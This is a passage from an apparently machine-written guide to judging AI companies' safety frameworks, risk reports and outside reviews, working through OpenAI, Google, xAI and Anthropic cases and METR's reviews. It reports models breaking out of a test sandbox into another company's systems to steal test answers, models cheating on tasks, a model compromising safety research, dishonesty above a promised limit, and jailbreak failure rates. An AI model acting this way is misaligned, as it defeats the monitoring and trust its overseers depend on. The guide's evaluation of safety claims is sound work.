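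I think the critics have the better reading, but I would still record the case as "disputed" because some of the framework's wording supports OpenAI. The facts alone wouldn't settle the dispute, though a ruling might. In February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. That silence doesn't clear the company, and anyone relying on this case should first check for a lawsuit or settlement.

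### What happened to OpenAI's safeguards afterwards

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more capable, unreleased model. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, the models reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI could no longer defend itself by saying its models lacked autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now.

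The incident shows that the danger in the disputed row was real. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in that row about models that could get around "sandboxing or monitoring services", and fifteen months later two of its models escaped from a sandbox. The incident doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise in February, because that alleged breach involved an earlier model.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company says its monitoring had focused on what it considered the riskiest work and had not covered all runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) with models at least as capable as Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI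 reports that it monitors every use of its next model, Astra, as an agent, including in training. This is much closer to what the critics had asked for in February.

The breach also set off a second dispute over a stricter clause. If a model reaches the "Critical" cyber threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Several experts told Fortune that the July models appeared to have reached that threshold. OpenAI didn't answer whether they had, and Johnston conceded that the definition is open to argument because it requires attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels".

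In August OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold, but it continued smaller-scale training. The framework doesn't define "further development", so it's unclear whether these steps amount to halting it. OpenAI could also argue that the stronger safeguards listed in its announcement were enough to lift the halt.

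### Google and the week before the model card

The only detailed public account of the second case is Gallagher's. Google's safety framework commits the company to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model uses more computing time on a problem. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model whose safety evaluation Google relied on, had scored 31.1%.

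When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found no reason to hold Deep Think back. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the public had therefore used a frontier model with no published evaluation for seven days.

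The jump in the score looks like a material increase by any ordinary meaning, though the comparison exaggerates it because some of the gain must come from the extra computing time. A fairer comparison would be with the previous version of Deep Think. A higher score on reasoning puzzles also doesn't show that a model has become better at tasks such as helping with a biological weapon, but the purpose of a new evaluation is to find that out.

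This dispute is mainly about facts that Google has. The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, requires an evaluation but doesn't mention publishing one. Google may have kept the promise if it ran the additional tests before 12 February, but not if it ran them after the questions started. The spokesperson's second answer fits either possibility. It is also hard to reconcile with the first answer, because tests that already applied would not need supplementing. The promise is best recorded as "impossible to check" unless Google publishes the dates and results of the tests and confirms which model Deep Think was using.

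If Deep Think was running on a new model, publishing the risk assessment a week late might have violated SB 53. If it was running on the old model in a different mode, the duty to publish depends on whether the update counts as a substantial change.

### xAI and a limit with a number in it

The third promise is far more precise. In the *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made releasing a system conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK test compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers when pressured to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

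Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a coding model that customers could use through xAI and its partners. That was almost 22 percentage points over the limit. Chance can't explain the gap, because even a test of only 100 questions would have a standard error of about 4.5 points.

xAI doesn't mention the limit in the card. It suggests that its safety training may have raised the rate by teaching the model to answer everything that wasn't clearly harmful. It argues that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because the model is for coding and probably won't be widely used as a general assistant.

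This reply has several problems. The limit applied to "system deployment", with no exception for coding models. xAI itself says on the first page of the card that it ran the same tests as on Grok 4 because customers can use the model for general chat. The limit was also part of xAI's plan for preventing a loss of control over AI, and a dishonest model that edits files and runs programs is arguably more worrying in that respect than one that only talks. The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes a similar objection and calls the 50% limit itself "comically bad".

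xAI did leave itself a possible way out at the end of the framework, where it calls it "conceivable" that the benefits of a particular type of release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. But its example is a release to trusted parties who would use the model for cyber defence, and xAI didn't invoke this passage in the model card or present any weighing of benefits. I would record the promise as broken. Both figures come from xAI's own documents, and no outside testimony is necessary.

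The framework's second numerical limit got less attention. xAI promised to release a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions from an internal set. The model card reports that Grok Code Fast 1 answered 0% of harmful requests in a general refusal test, but it gives no result for the internal set. xAI may well have met this limit, but readers can't confirm it.

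A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came much closer to the limit. Gallagher reports a MASK figure of 49%, just inside it. xAI may have started to take the limit seriously, or it may have been training its models until they barely passed. It had no legal penalty to worry about when it released the earlier model, Grok Code Fast 1, because SB 53 took effect four months later. xAI (2025) reissued its framework on 31 December, the day before the law took effect.

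### Wording, facts and the next promise

| Case | What the dispute turns on | Record | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Wording: whether the safeguards depend on autonomy | Disputed | A legal ruling |
| Google, Deep Think | Facts that Google hasn't published | Impossible to check | The dates and results of its additional tests |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Facts that xAI published itself | Broken | Already settled by xAI's two documents |

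xAI has the worst record in this table partly because it made the clearest promise. If OpenAI had written "any model rated High, whatever its autonomy", its case would probably be "broken" too. DeepSeek, which the Future of Life Institute found had no published framework at all, can't appear in such a table. Someone who only counted broken promises would therefore prefer companies that promise little. A watchdog's list has a related weakness, because it collects suspected failures and leaves out the promises that companies quietly kept. A fair tally has to start from the frameworks themselves.

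After a dispute about a clause's wording, the next check is whether the company fixed it. OpenAI wrote in February that it would make its intended meaning clearer in future versions of the framework, and in August it announced a broader revision. If the new text makes the safeguards depend on autonomy, it should also specify how OpenAI will measure autonomy, because the old substitutes for a proper test were part of the problem.

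After a company has broken a numerical limit, a reader can check whether the next version of its safety document keeps that limit. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June has a section on loss of control, but it names no benchmark there and sets no limit on dishonesty. xAI promises instead to go ahead only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". Outsiders could catch the 2025 breach by comparing two numbers, but they can't check the new promise that way.

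## Using outside reviews of safety documents

Only xAI can determine whether a risk is "acceptable" under its new framework, because nobody else has the evidence. Readers can't check many of the strongest claims in other companies' safety documents for the same reason. A company can help by showing its evidence to an outside reviewer who then publishes an opinion. But a review can involve months of questions and tests or just a quick read of the public PDF, so readers have to examine the review as well as the document.

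### What to ask about a review

1. Who chose the reviewer, and who paid? A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle.
2. What could the reviewer see? This includes which version of the document, since companies revise drafts during a review.
3. Did the reviewer test anything, or only judge the argument?
4. Could the reviewer publish without the company's permission?
5. What did the company change afterwards?

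METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are good to practice on because each has an appendix with answers to most of these questions. The table covers three of the reviews.

| | 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 |
| What METR saw | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results |
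| METR's own evidence | Earlier capability tests | Capability tests, some still in development | Capability tests |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Check for confidential material | The same, plus a general veto | The same, plus a general veto |

The 2025 and Opus 4.6 reviews do not mention whether Anthropic paid for them.

### The 2025 pilot

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with an internal review and an outside review by METR. The report was practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful things the models might do on their own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the models were unreliable at long and complex tasks, couldn't dependably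 hide their reasoning on such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report, but how the reviewers got there is more informative than their agreement. They sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on, including that training had not penalised the models for what they wrote in their reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a worse guide to the behaviour, as Google's accident with Gemini showed. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. No reader of the public text could have caught the problem, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

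METR also wanted to go through the checklist with employees who had not seen their employer's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power used for its models had grown. The review therefore depended heavily on Anthropic answering honestly.

METR's main objection was that Anthropic had relied on a claim about hidden reasoning in complex tasks even where simple reasoning might be enough, such as recognising a test. METR thought some of the conclusions may have been overconfident as a result, but did not think this added up to a significant risk in models this limited.

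An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor, because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems by then. The number of objections in a published review is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the company's first draft. Anthropic's check for confidential material did not change METR's text.

### Claude Opus 4.6

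The next review took three weeks instead of ten. Anthropic revised its report partway through, so METR wrote one review of the February text and another of the March text. When METR (2026) published both reviews, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version. Anyone using a review should check that it covers the version they are reading.

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the March version, the reviewers again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but they had more doubts. They graded each claim separately on its reasoning, its information and whether they agreed with it. They were "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. They knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and wondered what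 else it had missed.

Some of that came from METR's own testing. While measuring the length of tasks the model could complete, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for its predecessor. METR cautions that it used different infrastructure and different methods to detect cheating for the two models.

Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's capabilities. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but also thought it slightly more likely that the other results contained undiscovered errors. Readers can draw both conclusions from any correction that makes a model look safer.

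METR said it agreed partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about the risk, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A review that relies on it can't show that the decision was justified at the time.

After Anthropic's revisions, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Its recommendations are worth reading for the facts they contain. One urges Anthropic to expand monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, "from 10% to closer to 100%", which shows that the monitoring covered only 10% in early 2026.

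Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's entire review. METR was free to tell people that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders might have noticed if the review never appeared. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact secrets but not block publication.

### A conclusion the report did not support

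The third review covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI that automates research and development. Anthropic's argument went roughly like this:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even with modest improvements to its tools.
2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model cannot automate those either.
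4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the first step rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most reassuring answer they could give to the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 0.1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey could not have distinguished a very low risk from one of nearly 50%. METR suggested adding an option for "<1%" or letting people write in a number.

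Five employees initially gave other answers. Three thought the model would probably reach that level within three months, and two thought it already had. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But a follow-up limited to the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring, because anyone who had ticked "unlikely" by mistake had no chance to reconsider.

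METR also found two problems later in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic gave no real argument that AI research would be the first field to become dangerous, though METR thought this was probably right. AI might also become dangerous before it fully automates research, because progress could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR summed up its original review by writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR still agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

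The updated review makes the same judgement as the original, which METR recommends that people read. Anthropic had written that none of the survey's five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it dropped that objection and a minor one, and raised its grade for the presentation of the evidence to "sufficient". The correction made the description of the survey accurate but did not make the survey more informative.

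Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 was unsupported rather than wrong, so the remedy was better evidence. A wrong conclusion would have meant that the model was dangerous in this respect and needed a safeguard or a delay. Better evidence matters even when everyone agrees on the conclusion, because the method gets used again on the next model. A survey that can't distinguish a 1% chance of danger from a 45% chance wouldn't reveal a problem until employees thought the danger was at least as likely as not. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, to which the review does not apply. Seven months later, the company declared that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

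This risk was "named only" in February on Anthropic's evidence alone, because a "ruled out" verdict needs supporting tests. A reader who adds METR's evidence can rule the risk out for Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models, but should credit METR for that.

### A rating that moved while the argument stayed put

Readers tend to compare a report's headline rating with the previous one. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Its April update on Mythos Preview called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the company's estimate had risen without the label changing. The August risk report then raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

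The August change is odder. Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low" even though it wrote, as quoted by The Next Web, that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It chose "low" because it trusted those arguments less after the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. In a later system card, Anthropic again attributed the rating to "increased uncertainty".

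This is coherent. To illustrate with invented numbers, the risk might be 0.1% if a company's argument is sound and 10% if it isn't.

overall risk = chance sound × 0.1% + chance unsound × 10%

If the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 0.2%. If an embarrassing incident raises that chance to 5%, the overall risk triples to about 0.6%, even though no step of the argument has changed.

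Mowshowitz, who disputes several of the report's claims, agrees with the rating on these grounds. He would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted every claim. But he complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. The company had a second reason for doubt. Axios quotes it as being "less confident in this assessment" of its unreleased Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR had found a similar weakness in February.

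The two ratings also cover slightly different things. February's was mainly about Opus 4.6, and August's was about stronger models. Anthropic's description of the threat in February included models making "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but Mowshowitz notes that the August version excludes honest mistakes. A reader comparing ratings therefore needs to check the definition, the models and the stated reason before drawing conclusions from the labels. If the rating goes from "low" back to "very low", the same check would show whether Anthropic had added a safeguard or had only gone a few months without an incident.

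An outside review would have been particularly useful here, since The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic disagreed about raising the rating. Anthropic changed the policy on 29 April to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested one when the August report came out, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time. METR later reviewed the section on automated research.

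Anthropic published a review by its own model, Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents, Slack channels and code and spent 24 minutes on the review. This isn't an outside review, but it included criticisms that Anthropic called fair, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".

### Grading a claim when the evidence is withheld

Companies have good reasons to redact parts of a safety document. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave two: publishing the text would increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. A full description of how a bioweapon filter works, for example, would help people get around it.

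METR judged the redactions in the first two reports on their scope, the stated justification, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements. It considered all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage. In the pilot, METR asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted facts about the differences between its models. Anthropic then disclosed in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, without revealing either. So a company can at least tell readers what kind of evidence it has withheld.

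The hard case is an incident that Anthropic redacted completely from the August report. In the Mythos 5 review, the model rated it among the most informative incidents about alignment and suggested that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Readers know that the incident exists and almost nothing else. The February report similarly has a redacted appendix, listed in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]".

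A redaction can be justified even if the claim is false. The table shows how to treat the claim.

| Situation | How to grade the claim |
|---|---|
| The claim stands on the published evidence | Ignore the redaction |
| An outsider read the withheld evidence and describes how well it supports the claim | Count it, at the strength the outsider gives it |
| An outsider confirmed only that the redaction was appropriate | Treat the evidence as missing |
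| Nobody outside the company has seen it | Treat the evidence as missing |

If the only evidence that a safeguard works is missing, the risk counts as "named only". This can be harsh on a company with an excellent secret safeguard, but the company can change the verdict by showing the evidence to a reviewer.

A safety document can rely on unpublished evidence even where nothing is redacted. METR found no specific redactions to comment on in the section on automated research, but that section relied substantially on an internal survey, internal tests and internal monitoring that the public could not see. A claim that begins "our internal evaluations suggest" therefore deserves the same treatment as a redacted paragraph.

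### Reviews without the company's help

A reviewer can avoid vetoes and nondisclosure agreements by using only public documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, took this approach. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested them when the analysis came out, because the company had shut both down worldwide to comply with an American export-control order.

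Simula's main finding was that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods, and others need very large computing budgets or settings that the public version of the model doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that leaked into training data.

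A result that nobody can reproduce may still be correct, and it can count as evidence from the company, but no outsider has confirmed it. This matters a good deal for a "ruled out" verdict, which may rest entirely on a low score that only the company could have measured.

Simula's other criticism is that Anthropic's card reports declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. One of these is a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers consider this the clearest case of the card presenting the model as better than the evidence shows. The criticism needed no special access, since any reader can compare each headline with the results beneath it.

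A reviewer can sometimes have both access and independence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the reviewers' own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of grading a company's argument. The reviewers tested internal models and could read the models' reasoning. The companies decided which of their private evidence METR could disclose but, according to METR, "had no editorial control". METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had withheld anything else important to its conclusions, so readers have less to guess about what was left out.

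### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Outside checking may soon become more common. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The date comes from a meeting with the Trump administration's AI task force and adds detail to an accord the companies signed in September.

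| What each company has agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum in-house standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent board members to check compliance (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

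Very little is known about what the auditors will do. The commitment is voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The list of deadlines also doesn't specify what the auditors will examine, whether they will run tests, or whether the public will see their findings.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards have to exist. Those standards are internal, so an auditor might check only whether a company follows its own rules. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors apply standards that the companies didn't write.

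The terms of an auditor's contract matter more than the auditor's name. A reader can check whether the contract gives the auditor access to unredacted evidence, permission to test models that only staff use, and the right to publish criticism. A system card that says only that the company "has engaged an external auditor" gives no more evidence about any particular safeguard than the company's own assurance would.

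## Worked example on cyberattack misuse in three companies' documents

This example examines the risk that people use a model to carry out cyberattacks. It covers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November; and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whose safety report dates from October. All three companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, but anyone judging today whether the risk is mitigated has to rely on what the companies have already published.

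### Fixing the risk and the documents first

Company chapters on "cyber" tend to mix two risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, distinguishes the risk that malicious people use the model for attacks from the risk that the model attacks something on its own initiative. Only the first is misuse. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests are examples of the second, because nobody wanted those models to attack real targets.

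This affects which numbers go into the record. The post's most striking result comes from a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding systems instead of doing its task in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is good news about how GPT-6 Astra behaves when left alone, but the test doesn't measure how it responds when a criminal customer asks for an attack, so the record leaves the result out. It also leaves out Fortune's (2026) report that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, because that concerns how well the company monitors its own agents.

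For each company, the reader needs the system card, the safety framework in force on release day, any risk report and the launch announcement. Each figure in the record needs a model name and a date beside it, because versions are easy to confuse. OpenAI published cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 less than eleven weeks apart, and Anthropic published cards for versions 5.1 and 5.2 ten weeks apart. Cards also change after publication. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has entries for three dates in September, and one entry corrects health scores from a misconfigured test.

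### What the models can do with safeguards off

The best outside evidence on capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's models on its hardest practice network, built to resemble a well-defended company's. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, so the network wasn't easy.

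Twelve successes out of 12 put the true success rate above 76%, by the Wilson method used earlier for filters. But the test conditions were easier than in real life. The institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models extra starting access. It also puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 a run.

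The institute ran these tests with safeguards off, so they measure capability and can't show whether OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped a customer who asked for the same attack. The results do mean that nobody can record this risk as "ruled out" for GPT-6.2 Astra. Each run costs $168, which won't stop an attacker from trying again, so it's important to know what happens to users who persist.

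### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating requires

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new card in which OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical as well.

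This rating triggers a halt in development until OpenAI has specified matching safeguards. OpenAI set a qualitative standard for those safeguards, which "must robustly prevent malicious actors" from using the model for either kind of attack in the definition. The company also delayed parts of the model's development and release, and concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

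The documents show that OpenAI slowed down, wrote a standard and judged that it had met it. They are weaker on measurement, because they attach no numbers to "robustly" and "sufficiently". OpenAI restarted its largest held-back training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating and set out the standard. It says it restarted the run only after new safety and security requirements were in place, which, on a generous reading, could mean that it applied the stricter rules before it had to. But outsiders can't compare those requirements with a standard that OpenAI published afterwards. OpenAI had also announced a broader revision of the framework in August, so anyone checking GPT-6.2 should use the text in force on 17 November.

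### Evidence on OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI describes three layers of protection: training the model to refuse, classifiers that watch for misuse, and later detection that lets the company act against offenders. Accounts that look risky get a model that refuses more. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of requests and GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5%, about four fifths fewer.

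That compares two different models, but the reader would like to see the same model with and without a safeguard. The comparison probably also favors the newer model. OpenAI explains in the September card that its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to beat past GPT models, so older models were bound to do worse on it. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which makes GPT-6 Astra's results on the set more believable.

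The card's jailbreak tests also leave out the classifiers, so they measure only one layer. If the 8.5% failure rate is for the model alone, someone who tries ten times has about a 59% chance of getting through, as in the earlier table of repeated attempts. If the classifiers hypothetically blocked nine in ten of the answers the model should have refused, the failure rate would fall to 0.85% and the chance over ten tries to about 8%. A reader who has only the 91.5% figure can't tell which situation applies.

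The September card does include a more useful kind of test, one much closer to what a persistent criminal would do. An attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt within a given budget.

None of these results carries over to GPT-6.2, because OpenAI found that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted their refusal boundaries in response. Mowshowitz thinks it is good that OpenAI reported this plainly but considers the problem only partly fixed. A reader who copied 91.5% into the record for GPT-6.2 would be using a score from before the decline. The record should instead use a score from jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that were run after the adjustment.

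OpenAI's safeguards deliberately don't cover all users equally. The company planned to give advanced cybersecurity access to GPT-6 Astra first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It measured the model's published hacking scores with that access, so they show what could be done by an approved user or someone who had stolen an approved user's account. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialist model for finding and fixing security flaws, which has its own system card. A complete assessment of coverage therefore has to draw on more than one system card, and it should also include how many people have the looser access and how OpenAI monitors them.

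OpenAI says outsiders took part in its jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra. Biology offers an example of firmer confirmation. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model with full safeguards, with the biological classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards at all. On one sensitive task, every version with full safeguards refused, but an early version with the classifiers off rarely did, so the other safeguard layer was barely working. SecureBio would have missed this problem if it had tested only the complete system. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request on that task, and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before release. The report is good evidence about a biological safeguard, but it doesn't count as evidence about cyber safeguards.

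The verdict for OpenAI is "partly mitigated". OpenAI names specific safeguards, its framework requires them, and there is evidence that an earlier version worked. The main reason the verdict isn't stronger is that jailbreak resistance dropped. To earn a stronger verdict, OpenAI would need to report how often all the safeguards together fail on GPT-6.2, alongside the failure rate for the same requests without them.

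### Where Anthropic deals with cyberattacks

Anthropic sells one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos differs only in having more permissive safeguards.

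Anthropic assesses cyberattacks outside the evaluations for its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the August risk report, which was written under that policy, is the wrong place to look for this risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, published in September, shows the same division. Its chapter on the policy covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and alignment, while cyber has a separate chapter. The 5.2 card keeps this arrangement.

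Anthropic describes the policy as its framework for "the most serious, catastrophic risks", so it presumably thinks cyberattack misuse is either less serious or better handled elsewhere. That is debatable, since OpenAI puts a very similar danger in its highest category. The choice also matters in practice, because Anthropic's duty to report noteworthy changes applies to safeguards described in a risk report, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request an outside review applies to risk reports. A cyber safeguard that appears only in a system card gets neither protection.

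Anthropic's compliance framework covers a wider set of risks, including those the company must assess under the EU's code of practice. But Gallagher found that the framework attached no binding safeguards to its risk tiers when it came out. On the second question, whether the company is obliged to apply the safeguard, Anthropic's documents are much weaker than OpenAI's.

The September card is stronger on safeguards. Its cyber chapter has separate sections on capability, the harms the safeguards cover, and how well they resist attack. The last section includes both internal and external testing. Classifiers on Fable 5.1 block risky exchanges, and Anthropic has deliberately set them to block some harmless ones too. But they let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. Defenders need to do this and attackers can do it too, so Anthropic has come close to accepting the risk for that one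 activity.

Anthropic's main result is that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1". How reassuring that is depends on how hard people looked and what "critical" means. The result is also consistent with any number of less severe jailbreaks. Anthropic has proposed its own severity scale but acknowledges that the field has no agreed one, and OpenAI is working on a common scale with industry partners. Until there is one, "no critical jailbreak" at one company can't be compared with a refusal rate at another.

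Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that in July Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks the jailbreak behind the American export controls "in over 99% of cases". This doesn't show that the classifier blocks 99% of attacks, because the figure covers only one known technique and an attacker who hears about the fix will use another.

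Mythos 5.1 also accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. This matters particularly for cyberattacks, because an attacker can claim to be a security tester, and it means that protection depends more on the classifiers. The same underlying model powers Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests fixes, which every Claude Enterprise customer can use. Contractors had no bioweapon classifiers for eleven months, so a reader would want Anthropic to show that it has checked the cyber classifiers on every platform, including Claude Security.

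Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report is also evidence of harm that safeguards didn't prevent. The company caught each case in a report like this after somebody had started misusing a model, so each case shows that blocking failed at least once and detection eventually worked. As with fraud bans, the number of cases depends partly on detection, so it isn't a failure rate. Whether a case counts against a safeguard depends on which model the attacker used, whether the safeguard was meant to block that kind of request, and how much damage came before the ban. The report can't show that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 failed, because that model came out in November.

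Anthropic also gets the verdict "partly mitigated", for different reasons. Its documents are clearer than OpenAI's about what the classifiers allow, and outsiders tested the safeguards on version 5.1. But the company has little written obligation to keep the safeguards, and its most precise figure covers a single technique on a model two versions old.

### Google's report and the limits of a heading

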